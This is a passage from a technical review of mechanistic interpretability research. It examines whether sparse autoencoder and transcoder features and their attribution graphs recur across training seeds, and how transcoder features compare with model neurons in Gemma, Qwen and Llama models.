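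Interpretability scores are a poor substitute for comparing features across seeds. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found similar scores in many settings. Features from the randomized models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe. One variant kept the trained token embeddings and randomized everything else. Comparing seeds on this variant would show how much of the features' stability comes from the embeddings alone.

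### Why features can vary while their subspace stays similar

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima of the training loss, since runs with different starting points may settle in different ones. But several dictionaries could also achieve the same lowest possible loss, in which case even perfect training would not make the runs agree.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues separates these two explanations. They prove that two runs approach the same encoder and decoder vectors, apart from their order, as the data grows if four conditions hold:

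- Both runs minimize the same objective.
- The loss on the training sample approaches the loss on the full distribution of activations.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
- Every dictionary with the lowest loss contains the same features.

Bad local minima violate the third condition, while ties between different dictionaries violate the fourth. The 8% plateau could come from either.

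Song and colleagues describe an idealized case in which no ties occur. Let $A$ be the matrix of decoder vectors and let $f$ and $f'$ be any two lists of activations with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The spark condition requires that

$$A f = A f' \quad \text{only if} \quad f = f',$$

so that no two sparse combinations of features produce the same vector. If two TopK dictionaries meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset, they must contain the same features up to order and scale.

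Real SAEs fall well short of these assumptions. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The dataset in the theorem contains $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ specially chosen combinations, where $F$ is the width. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is more than $10^{360}$. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that real runs will agree, though they still could, since a smaller dataset might be enough.

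Excess width can make runs disagree even when an SAE finds the true features, because there are many different ways to use the extra features. On artificial data with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched those from other runs with an average of only 0.77.

The artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which 20 of the 100 features lie in a single plane, break the spark condition directly. Each data point is the sum of 8 randomly chosen features. Suppose three of the features in the plane have length 1 and point at 0°, 60° and 120°. If the first and third are active together, their sum is

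$$(1,\,0) + (-0.5,\,0.87) = (0.5,\,0.87),$$

which is the feature at 60°. From that sum alone, it is impossible to tell whether one feature was active or two. An SAE can therefore describe the plane with different sets of directions at a similar loss, and the seed influences which set it learns. The 80 other features don't coincide in this way, which is why every run recovers them.

The SAEs recovered the plane only approximately. At a threshold of 0.7, every direction in a plane would match at least one of four evenly spaced vectors in it. Most features learned for this part of the data did not reappear, so many of them must have pointed partly out of the plane.

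Gerasimov and colleagues could still partly recover the true directions. They selected data points with one active unstable feature and subtracted the SAE's estimate of everything else. The remainders clustered around the true features in the plane, and the cluster centres were much more accurate than the unstable decoder vectors they replaced. The method requires knowing the number of features in advance, so it isn't practical for language models. But it shows that dictionaries can reconstruct data about equally well and still differ in how close they are to the features that generated it.

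### What this means for a node in a graph

If a node comes from a stable feature, another run would probably contain a similar feature, though its edges might differ. A node from an unstable feature may be one of several valid ways to describe the same region of activation space, as in the circle example. In that case, a claim about the whole group of related features would be safer than one about the pattern named in the node's label.

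The masking results suggest that unstable features matter little on ordinary text, because they have so little effect on the model's output. The firing rates also suggest that they would be a small minority of the nodes. Of the 64 features active on an average token in the GPT-2 SAEs, about 3 would be unstable and 38 stable. But the masking experiment did not include the remaining 23 or so, which are neither. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that when they built a dictionary from features that recurred across runs and trained it further, some of the features became less reproducible, which suggests that less reproducible directions help reconstruction.

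Averages over ordinary text can also be misleading for a single prompt. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand contributes little to the average loss, but it could be essential to the few prompts where it fires. In the acronym example, the model has to produce "DAG" from the first letters of three words. Unstable features tend to represent letter patterns and word fragments, so a circuit of this kind may depend on unstable features more than most circuits do.

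Almost all of this evidence comes from SAEs, and none of these experiments compared complete attribution graphs. Because a transcoder reads and writes at different points in the model, two features could write the same thing in response to different inputs, and comparing only their decoder vectors would not detect this difference. The proportion of features that return may also differ between SAEs and transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did measure it for two transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They required both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, and found that the transcoders shared about 30% of their features at a width of 32,000 and about 2% at a width of one million.

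## Whether the same graph returns under a new random seed

An edge joins two features, so it can return unchanged only if both features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a close match for about 30% of features at their smallest width. If matches at the two ends of an edge were independent, only about 9% of feature pairs would return intact. But this figure may understate how similar the graphs are. In the circle example, no feature in one dictionary had an exact match in the other, yet the total effect on a later feature was the same. Comparing two graphs fairly therefore requires a way to translate edges between dictionaries whose features don't correspond one-to-one.

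### Translating one graph into another

Li provides such a translation in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the paper described earlier on graphs between TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, and $E$ the matrix whose rows are the later SAE's encoder vectors. Let $J$ be the derivative of the model's layer in between, which describes how a small change in the stream before that layer alters the stream after it. The matrix

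$$W = E J D$$

then contains the virtual weight from every earlier feature to every later one. $J$ depends only on the model and the prompt, so retraining the SAEs changes only $D$ and $E$.

Suppose that every decoder and encoder vector in run A is a combination of vectors from run B:

$$D_A = D_B M, \qquad E_A = N E_B.$$

Each column of $M$ lists how much of each B decoder vector goes into one A decoder vector, and each row of $N$ does the same for an A encoder vector. Substituting these into the definition of $W_A$ puts $E_B J D_B$, which is $W_B$, between $N$ and $M$. The result is Li's transfer theorem:

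$$W_A = N W_B M.$$

Run A's virtual weights therefore follow entirely from run B's. A feature in one run doesn't need a counterpart in the other, and the two runs can have different widths. One-to-one matching is the special case in which each column of $M$ and each row of $N$ has at most one nonzero entry.

For example, take a downstream feature with the same encoder vector in both runs, so that only $M$ matters. Upstream, run A has a feature with decoder vector

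$$\mathbf{d}_{A} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_{B1} + 0.6\,\mathbf{d}_{B2}.$$

If the edges from B1 and B2 to the downstream feature have virtual weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the A edge has a weight of $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. If the downstream encoder vector in run A were also a combination of two B vectors, the A edge would be a weighted sum of four B edges.

But a graph for one prompt includes only active features. If B2 is inactive on this prompt, it does not appear in run B's graph, and the features that do appear recover only 0.8 of the 1.1. More generally, let $i$ and $j$ be an upstream and a downstream feature that are both active in run A. The estimate of the virtual weight between them from run B's graph alone is

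$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} N_{jl}\; w^{B}_{k \to l}\; M_{ki},$$

where $k$ and $l$ run over the upstream and downstream features that are active in B. Li proves that this estimate is exact if the combinations for A's active features use only features that are active in B. Otherwise part of the graph can be lost in translation, even if $M$ and $N$ are exact.

Despite this loss, the two graphs can agree on the total input to a feature. In the circle example, a point at 20° activates dictionary A's features at 0° and 90°, and dictionary B's features at 45° and 315°. The vector at 90° is 0.71 times B's 45° vector plus 0.71 times its 135° vector, but the 135° feature is inactive. If a later feature reads the 90° direction, its virtual weight from A's 90° feature is 1, and B's active features recover only half of this. Yet the total input is 0.34 in both graphs, from a single nonzero edge in A's graph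 and from edges of 0.64 and −0.30 in B's. A reader who saw only B's graph might conclude that the model was combining evidence for and against something.

In practice, $M$ and $N$ are never exact. Let $R_D$ be the part of A's decoder matrix that the combinations fail to reproduce, and $R_E$ the same for the encoder matrix. The error in the translated graph is then

$$E_A J R_D + R_E J D_B M,$$

where the first term comes from decoder vectors that don't fit and the second from encoder vectors that don't fit. How well the translation works on real dictionaries is therefore an empirical question.

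### The experiment on Pythia-70M

Li trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs, one pair per run, on layers 3 and 4 of the six-layer model Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active per token, and was trained on about 200 million activations. Six runs started from different random values, which gives 30 comparisons counting each direction separately. These runs also used the data in different orders, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the starting values. The other two runs shared their starting values and differed only in data order. This difference was mild because Li shuffled the activations only within blocks of one million.

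To find $M$ and $N$, Li approximated each vector in one run by a combination of vectors from the other run, with no negative coefficients. A greedy search added one vector at a time and stopped when the combination was as close to the original vector as a single vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would be, or when it had used 32 vectors.

The graph reconstruction score measures how well the translated graph $\widehat{W}_A$ matches the real one over many token positions $t$:

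$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert W_{A,t} - \widehat{W}_{A,t} \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert W_{A,t} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect translation scores 1, and a graph with no edges scores 0. These are the average scores on 1,024 token positions that Li kept out of training:

| Part of A's graph to reconstruct | B features available | Method | Different seeds | Different data order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | All | One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
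| All features | All | Combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active features | All | Combinations | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active features | Active only | Combinations | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Active features | Active only | One-to-one matching | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Over the whole graph, combinations recovered far more than one-to-one matching did, so two runs can have much more in common than comparing individual features suggests. But combinations of up to 32 vectors are flexible and might fit almost anything. To test this, Li randomly rotated all the vectors of the target run together, which keeps the angles between them but destroys their relationship to the source run. Combinations of the rotated vectors scored 0.13, so flexibility may explain some of the 0.57 but does not explain most of it.

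The combinations were often large. When Li allowed only one B vector for each A vector, the score on a separate sample was 0.25. It rose to 0.40 with four vectors and 0.57 with 32, and was still increasing. Before the experiment, Li had decided to count translations as compact if at least half of the vectors reached the required closeness, with a median of at most four B vectors each. The decoder vectors narrowly missed this standard because their median was five, although 71% were close enough. The encoder vectors missed it by much more, with only 24% close enough. It therefore seems harder to translate what a feature detects, which the encoder vector sets, than what it writes, which the decoder vector sets.

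The fit on active features, 0.85, is better than this, perhaps partly because active features are disproportionately the ones that fire often, and other studies found that frequent features match better across seeds. For reading graphs, the more important result is that the fit falls from 0.85 to 0.47 when run B's graph keeps only its own active features. The root-mean-square error then rises from about 39% to about 73% of the root-mean-square virtual weight. The drop was between 0.38 and 0.39 for each of the six source runs, so it does not come from one unusual SAE.

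Using combinations also helps much less once the inactive features are removed, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.36 for one-to-one matching. The extra agreement from combinations depends largely on features that a reader would not see in run B's graph.

Changing only the data order had almost the same effect, with a drop of 0.34. The two runs began with identical features, but by the end of training only 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For runs with different starting values, the figure had risen to about 20%. A shared starting point therefore preserves some resemblance but is far from enough to determine the graph. Researchers who publish a random seed would also need to fix the data order for anyone to reproduce their dictionary.

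### Features near the activation cutoff

A TopK SAE computes a raw activation for every feature and keeps only the k largest. Suppose k is 32, and two similar features have raw activations of 3.02 and 3.00, but only the first makes the top 32. In another run, slightly different encoder vectors could reverse their order. The graph would then lose one node and gain another, although the raw activations had hardly changed.

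To test whether such cases explain the drop, Li put some of B's inactive features back into its graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. Restoring the closest tenth recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%, roughly in proportion to the number of features restored. For the two runs that differed only in data order, restoring the closest tenth recovered 76%. Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from which features cross the cutoff, rather than from which features the dictionaries contain.

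"Near the cutoff" is a loose description, though, because a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600, or 50 times as many as were active. The missing features rank high among the inactive ones, but many may have been well short of activation. There is also a reason to expect a high rank. If an A feature is active, its direction is probably prominent in the model's activation at that token, so the B features that combine to give this direction should have fairly high raw activations, whether or not they make the top 32.

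Another measurement shows the threshold effect for individual features. For each active feature in the later SAE, Li looked for a feature in another run with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9. When there was one, it was active on the same token 84% of the time, compared with 8% for a randomly chosen token. So about one time in six, the feature appears in one graph and its near-copy is missing from the other. If the same rate applied independently at both ends of an edge, about 29% of edges between such features would lack at least one end.

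The effect on a finished attribution graph may be smaller than these scores suggest, because Li compared virtual weights without multiplying them by the source's activation. In the public TopK SAEs Li examined, the cutoff was 6 to 15% of the largest raw activation on the same token. A feature just above the cutoff therefore has edges about a tenth as strong as those of the most active feature, if their virtual weights are equal. Pruning would remove many of these weak edges. A score weighted by activation would probably show a smaller drop, but Li does not report such a score.

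The drop may also depend on the type of dictionary. Under TopK, a feature can become active only if another becomes inactive, and its activation jumps from zero to about the cutoff. Under ReLU, activations rise gradually from zero, so a feature that barely fires has little influence. In Li's intervention experiments, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next SAE. The features that became active or inactive accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in that SAE's activations in the public TopK SAEs, but only 5% in a ReLU SAE. JumpReLU lies between the two, since activations still jump at a threshold but features do not compete for a fixed number of places.

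Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that fixing the number of active features is a major cause of seed dependence. In their experiments, TopK, which fixes the number on each token, was about as unstable as BatchTopK, which fixes the average over a batch of tokens. Both were less stable than JumpReLU. These results concern whether features recur, and nobody has used JumpReLU dictionaries to repeat Li's comparison of graphs.

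Longer training might narrow the gap as well. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 15% of the labelled features in TopK SAEs were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. Li's SAEs were trained on 200 million activations, and the overlap between seeds was still rising when training ended, so their scores may overstate how much well-trained dictionaries would differ between seeds.

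### What a missing node means

If a node appears in one seed's graph but not in another's, the second dictionary may still contain a similar feature that fell below the cutoff. A researcher with both dictionaries can check by searching the second for features with similar decoder vectors and looking up their raw activations on the prompt. If a close counterpart lies just below the cutoff, the node's absence is weak evidence against the first graph. If no similar feature activates on the token, either the two dictionaries divide up the computation differently or one of them has missed part of it.

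A near miss can still change the second graph. In the worked example, suppose the A feature has an activation of 2 and contributes 2.2 to the downstream feature's input. If B represented the same thing with B1 at 1.6 and B2 at 1.2, they would contribute 1.6 and 0.6, which also add up to 2.2. If B2 is inactive, its 0.6 has to come from elsewhere, because the total input to the downstream feature depends only on the model and the shared encoder vector. Other features may supply it, or it may go into an error node. The second graph could then attribute that 0.6 differently, even though the dictionary contains the feature that would have made the two graphs agree.

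It is therefore risky to conclude from one graph that a model does not use some concept or intermediate step. Grouping related features into supernodes does not remove this risk, because supernodes contain only active features and so omit any that fell below the cutoff.

### The missing comparison of full attribution graphs

Li's graphs are much simpler than those of Ameisen and colleagues. They use residual-stream SAEs at two adjacent layers of a very small model, and have edges only between features at the same token position. The original model's attention and MLP stay in place between the two SAEs, as part of $J$, so they are the same for every seed.

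In a transcoder graph, features replace the MLPs. A path from the prompt to the output may pass through features at many layers, and a new seed can change all of them. The algebra of the transfer theorem still applies to direct edges between per-layer transcoder features, provided that $J$ comes only from the original model. The condition is stricter for a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and a single set of coefficients would have to work for all of them.

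It is hard to predict from Li's scores how differences would build up along longer paths. Another of Li's tests, which used a single set of dictionaries, suggests the accumulated error could be large. Li predicted how removing a feature would affect an SAE two layers later, and measured the error on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The median error was 0.88 when the prediction passed through the features of the SAE in the middle, and 0.05 when it stayed in the model's residual stream until the last step. Most of the difference arose because the first method ignored changes in the part of the activation that the middle SAE did not reconstruct. Attribution graphs have a similar limitation because their error nodes stay fixed.

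A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that retrained a full set of transcoders with different seeds and compared the resulting attribution graphs for the same prompts. In the closest experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features, but not graphs, at a single layer. Features shared between seeds accounted for about 30% of all activations at a width of 32,000 and 14% at a width of one million, which gives a rough idea of what share of graph nodes at that layer would have a close match. At the larger width, shared features made up only 2% of the dictionary, but they fired more often than the others.

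A full comparison would also need a baseline, because graphs can differ even if the dictionary stays the same. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned one Gemma 2 2B graph at nine deliberately varied settings, and pairs of the resulting graphs shared, on average, only a third of the edges that appeared in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined circuits found by scoring the causal effects of a model's components, and showed that small changes in input data or method settings can produce very different circuits. Unless researchers hold the prompts and pruning settings fixed, they could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the seed.

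Agreement between seeds also depends on what is compared. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and averages their decoder vectors into directions for changing the model's behaviour. The two seeds selected different example prompts, while the SAEs stayed the same. For one behaviour, the circuits shared 58% of the edges that appeared in either version, and the averaged directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. For another, the edge overlap was higher, at 77%, but the cosine similarity was lower, at 0.90. Averaging over many features hides differences between individual edges, so a cross-seed study that compared only combined directions could find close agreement between graphs with quite different paths.

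## Model neurons as a fixed reference for transcoder features

Comparing two dictionaries shows whether they agree, but not whether either matches the model. The model's neurons offer an outside check because they stay the same when a transcoder is retrained. The features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to single neurons are the best candidates so far for graph nodes that reflect the model rather than the dictionary.

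### Matching a feature to a neuron

A feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so the comparison needs the same two vectors for each neuron. The decoder vector is simply the vector that the neuron adds to the MLP's output. The encoder vector is less obvious, because Gemma, Qwen and Llama models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads its input along two directions. With $\mathbf{g}_i$ for the gate vector of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ for its other input vector, the activation is

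$$a_i = \sigma(\mathbf{g}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\sigma$ is near zero for very negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. When the gate is open, the activation is close to the product of the two dot products. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so if their lengths are similar, the product is most positive when $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\mathbf{g}_i + \mathbf{u}_i$ and most negative when it points along $\mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{u}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units, one for each sign of its activation. Each unit has its own encoder vector, and their decoder vectors are opposite.

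A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. The cutoff has some basis because these features form a separate cluster in most of the transcoders, although the best cutoff varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

It is important to match the encoder as well as the decoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled feature-neuron pairs with similar decoder vectors and compared the neuron's activation on a token where the feature fired with its activation on one where it did not. When the encoder cosine was between 0.7 and 0.85, the neuron's activation was higher on the token where the feature fired about 98% of the time. When the cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5, this was true only about 61% of the time, not far above chance. Even with a good match, a neuron feature typically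 fires about a third as often as its neuron.

### How common neuron features are

In the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary as model size grows. Two-thirds of the way through the model, their share is 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter version and 37.1% in the 27-billion one. They fire much more often than other features, so they account for a larger share of all activations, 57.9% and 82.8% respectively.

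Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders, including two CLTs. At the same depth and with a threshold of 0.6, neuron features accounted for more than 50% of activations in ten of them. With a stricter threshold of 0.7 and an average over the whole second half of the model, they did so in seven. In the first half of the model, the share ranged from 10% to 46%. It was usually lower than in the second half, but Qwen 3 1.7B had 26% in its first half and 14% in its second.

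Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski built up to 200 graphs with each of nine transcoders and kept the 25 most influential features per token. In the last third of the layers, 38 to 72% of the remaining feature nodes were neuron features, compared with 11 to 27% in the first third. Stricter pruning usually reduced the share in the first third but left the share in the last third roughly unchanged for most models. The most influential early nodes are therefore mostly features without a matching neuron, so a reader has less evidence from outside the transcoder for the start of a traced path than for its end.

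### Neuron features across seeds

To see how a feature matching a neuron relates to that feature recurring after retraining, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting values, and each had 64 active features per token. The threshold for a match was 0.7 on both vectors, for neurons and for features from the other transcoder alike.

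| Width | Shared features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features among shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 thousand | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65 thousand | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128 thousand | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256 thousand | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every width. Only about 9% of other features recur in the narrowest dictionary, and 1% in the widest. A pair of SAEs trained on the same layer's MLP outputs gave a similar result. Under a looser definition, 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

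Making the dictionary 32 times as wide slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the final count of 22,000 is close to the 20,480 units obtained by splitting each of the layer's neurons by sign. But fewer than half of the shared features are neuron features, so they are not a list of those units. Shared features that match no neuron grew from 2,200 to 11,500, which is about three quarters of the total increase. Wider dictionaries therefore found more recurring structure beyond single neurons. Neuron features still account for 77% of the activations of shared features at the largest width.

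JumpReLU transcoders are a clearer exception. At a width of 262,000, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 shared features did not match a neuron. A TopK transcoder trained with the same code had 28,000 shared features and 14,000 neuron features. The two also differed in sparsity, with about 30 and 64 active features per token, so the activation function may not explain the whole gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the shared JumpReLU features represent. Their conclusion that neuron features are the main stable part of a transcoder fits their TopK transcoders much better than their JumpReLU ones.

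### Jacobian alignment

A recurring feature could still misrepresent what the MLP does. One way to check is to compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to a small change in their input. The MLP's response is its Jacobian, a matrix containing the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate. In a transcoder, an active feature detects changes along its encoder vector and passes them on along its decoder vector. The transcoder's Jacobian is therefore

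$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \mathbf{d}_i\,\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}.$$

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector.

The Jacobian of a gated MLP is also a sum, with one term $\mathbf{w}_j\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}$ for each neuron $j$, where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the vector that the neuron writes and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the input direction to which it is currently most sensitive. The alignment between one feature's term and one neuron's term is

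$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{v}_j).$$

The alignment is 0.81 when both cosines are 0.9, but only 0.09 when both are 0.3. A feature with the same output direction as a neuron adds nothing to the match with that neuron if their input directions are perpendicular.

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied this test to Gemma Scope 2, a set of JumpReLU transcoders from Google DeepMind. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone had about the same alignment, while the other features alone had only about 0.05. The full transcoder and its neuron features also had nearly equal alignment in the late layers of the 12-billion and 27-billion models. Keeping only the most active neurons, without a transcoder, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers.

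This matters for attribution graphs because a path through a feature implies that the MLP would pass on a change as the feature does. The test gives little support for this in most non-neuron features, even though they improve the reconstruction of the MLP's output. If the recurring JumpReLU features behave like the non-neuron features in Gemma Scope, they could appear in every run without responding to changes as the MLP does.

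Even the neuron features' alignment of 0.3 is low, although no sum of so few terms could reach 1. The Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, whereas experimenters usually set a feature to zero or scale it up several-fold. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test alignment under such interventions, and they separated the contribution of neuron features from that of other features only in JumpReLU transcoders.

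### How far features move from their starting values

Non-neuron features may differ between seeds partly because training barely changes some of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the initial encoder vectors of a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features and compared them with the final ones. For neuron features, the median cosine similarity between the initial and final vectors was close to zero, so training had replaced the random direction. For non-neuron features, the median was 0.48, and many had a similarity above 0.8. Such a feature would not reappear with another seed because much of its direction is left over from the random initialization.

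Most live features in a JumpReLU transcoder moved far from their starting directions, including those that matched no neuron. Only features that never fired stayed close in large numbers. The initial encoder vectors had the same length in both transcoders, and the amount of training text was similar (about 490 million tokens for TopK and 400 million for JumpReLU), so neither explains the difference. One possible reason is that an ordinary TopK loss updates a feature only on tokens where it is among the $k$ largest, while the JumpReLU loss included an extra term that also acted on features below their thresholds. But the training code and learning rates also differed, and firing frequency did not fully account for which features moved.

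Researchers can instead use neuron initialization, which starts each encoder vector in the direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with 10% noise, and the decoder vectors at zero. At a width of 256,000, this raised the share of features whose encoder vector had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron from 11% to 92%. For decoder vectors, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer features dead. However, the 0.5 cutoff is generous. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required a cosine above 0.6 for both vectors, about 69% of the features still did not count as neuron features.

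The resulting dictionary is very different but not much worse. With 32 active features per token, the unexplained variance rose from 19.5% to 20.9%, while alignment with the MLP's Jacobian rose slightly, from 0.225 to 0.238. Reconstruction therefore gives little reason to prefer either dictionary, and the starting values strongly affect which one training produces. Two runs that both start at neurons share many of their initial directions, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between runs that start at random.

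### Line breaks and addition

Two case studies examine neuron features in specific computations. Other researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular distances from the start of a line and help the model predict line breaks. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and recorded how activity varied with character position. Of the eight features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven had a matching neuron that peaked at the same position. One of the seven resembled its neuron in this pattern of activity but not in its weights.

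Across all layers, 142 features passed a loose filter for having a peak of some kind, and only 27 of them were neuron features. Many of the 142 had no sharp peak, so these figures do not contradict the seven out of eight. But the close match applies to a small, clean group of features in the layers where the model represents line position most clearly.

Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In one of three transcoders for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 87 of about 131,000 features wrote to the same small subspace as these neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, almost as much as zeroing the neurons did.

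Of those features, 63 had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with one of the neurons. Removing only these reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the paper calls them artifacts of incomplete training. That description seems too strong, because removing the 24 after the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. The remaining features may partly compensate for the missing ones, or the model may tolerate some loss in this subspace before it starts to fail. In either case, testing a group of features by itself can understate its contribution.

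### What transcoders capture that neurons miss

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for narrow patterns such as common word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs, including "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they chose the single unit (a feature or neuron) that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. It did 75.6% of the time for Gemma Scope features and never for Gemma 3 4B neurons. Combinations of neurons could still detect the pairs well.

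The size of this advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. An ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B passed the same check for 2.6% of word pairs. A Matryoshka version, which is also trained to reconstruct the output from smaller subsets of its dictionary, passed for 21.7%. Whether a graph has a node for "social security" may therefore depend more on the training method than on the model.

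A prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how this can change a graph. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the word activates three neurons, but none of them is specific to red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". With Gemma Scope, the pruned graph contains features that match these neurons and share much of their ambiguity. With a TopK transcoder, it contains features whose strongest activations are all on "red". The decoder vector of one of these is approximately

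$$0.68\,\mathbf{n}_1 + 0.38\,\mathbf{n}_2 + 0.15\,\mathbf{n}_3 + 0.09\,\mathbf{n}_4,$$

where $\mathbf{n}_1$ belongs to the red-and-transparent neuron and $\mathbf{n}_2$ to the colour neuron. The combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The TopK graph is easier to read, but the neurons do not settle whether "red" is a unit that the model uses or a convenient summary of several units. The two transcoders also read and wrote at slightly different points, so activation function was not the only difference.

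Sparse neuron graphs can also leave more unexplained than transcoder graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from Gemma Scope had higher replacement scores than graphs from the same number of neurons, but graphs from the TopK transcoders did not. A graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of exactly 1, because nothing is missing, but it would be far too large to read.

Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLPs throughout the model with either transcoders or only the most active neurons, and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the original model's. The neurons worked badly at first. Adding a trained linear map to each layer's output brought their predictions closer to the original's than those of transcoders, even though the neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore matter little for the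 model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours neurons, because the map was trained partly to match the original's predictions, while the usual transcoder loss only measures reconstruction.

### Tracing circuits directly in neurons

If neurons are good enough units, researchers can trace a circuit without training a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and setting those neurons to their average activations instead removed almost all of it. Circuits of SAE features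 needed about as many units.

SAEs did better than neurons in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as the neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, before the MLP mixes their contributions into that vector, and circuits traced at this earlier point were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored each neuron's importance. The standard method averages gradients over ten altered versions of the activations. Their method treats the nonlinearities as constant multipliers for the prompt under study, much as attribution graphs do, and needs only one gradient calculation. It preserved the model's behaviour with fewer neurons. Using neurons removes the dictionary as a source of variation, but the graph still depends on the scoring method.

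They then traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. The neuron circuit in Llama had 257 members. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

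This is stronger evidence for the intermediate step through Texas than a second transcoder graph would be, because it did not involve a transcoder. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. Manipulating the "state" group also did not change the model's top answer. And Llama is a different model from Haiku, so the result shows that two models can use similar steps, not that the original graph of Haiku was correct in detail.

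### How interpretable the neurons are

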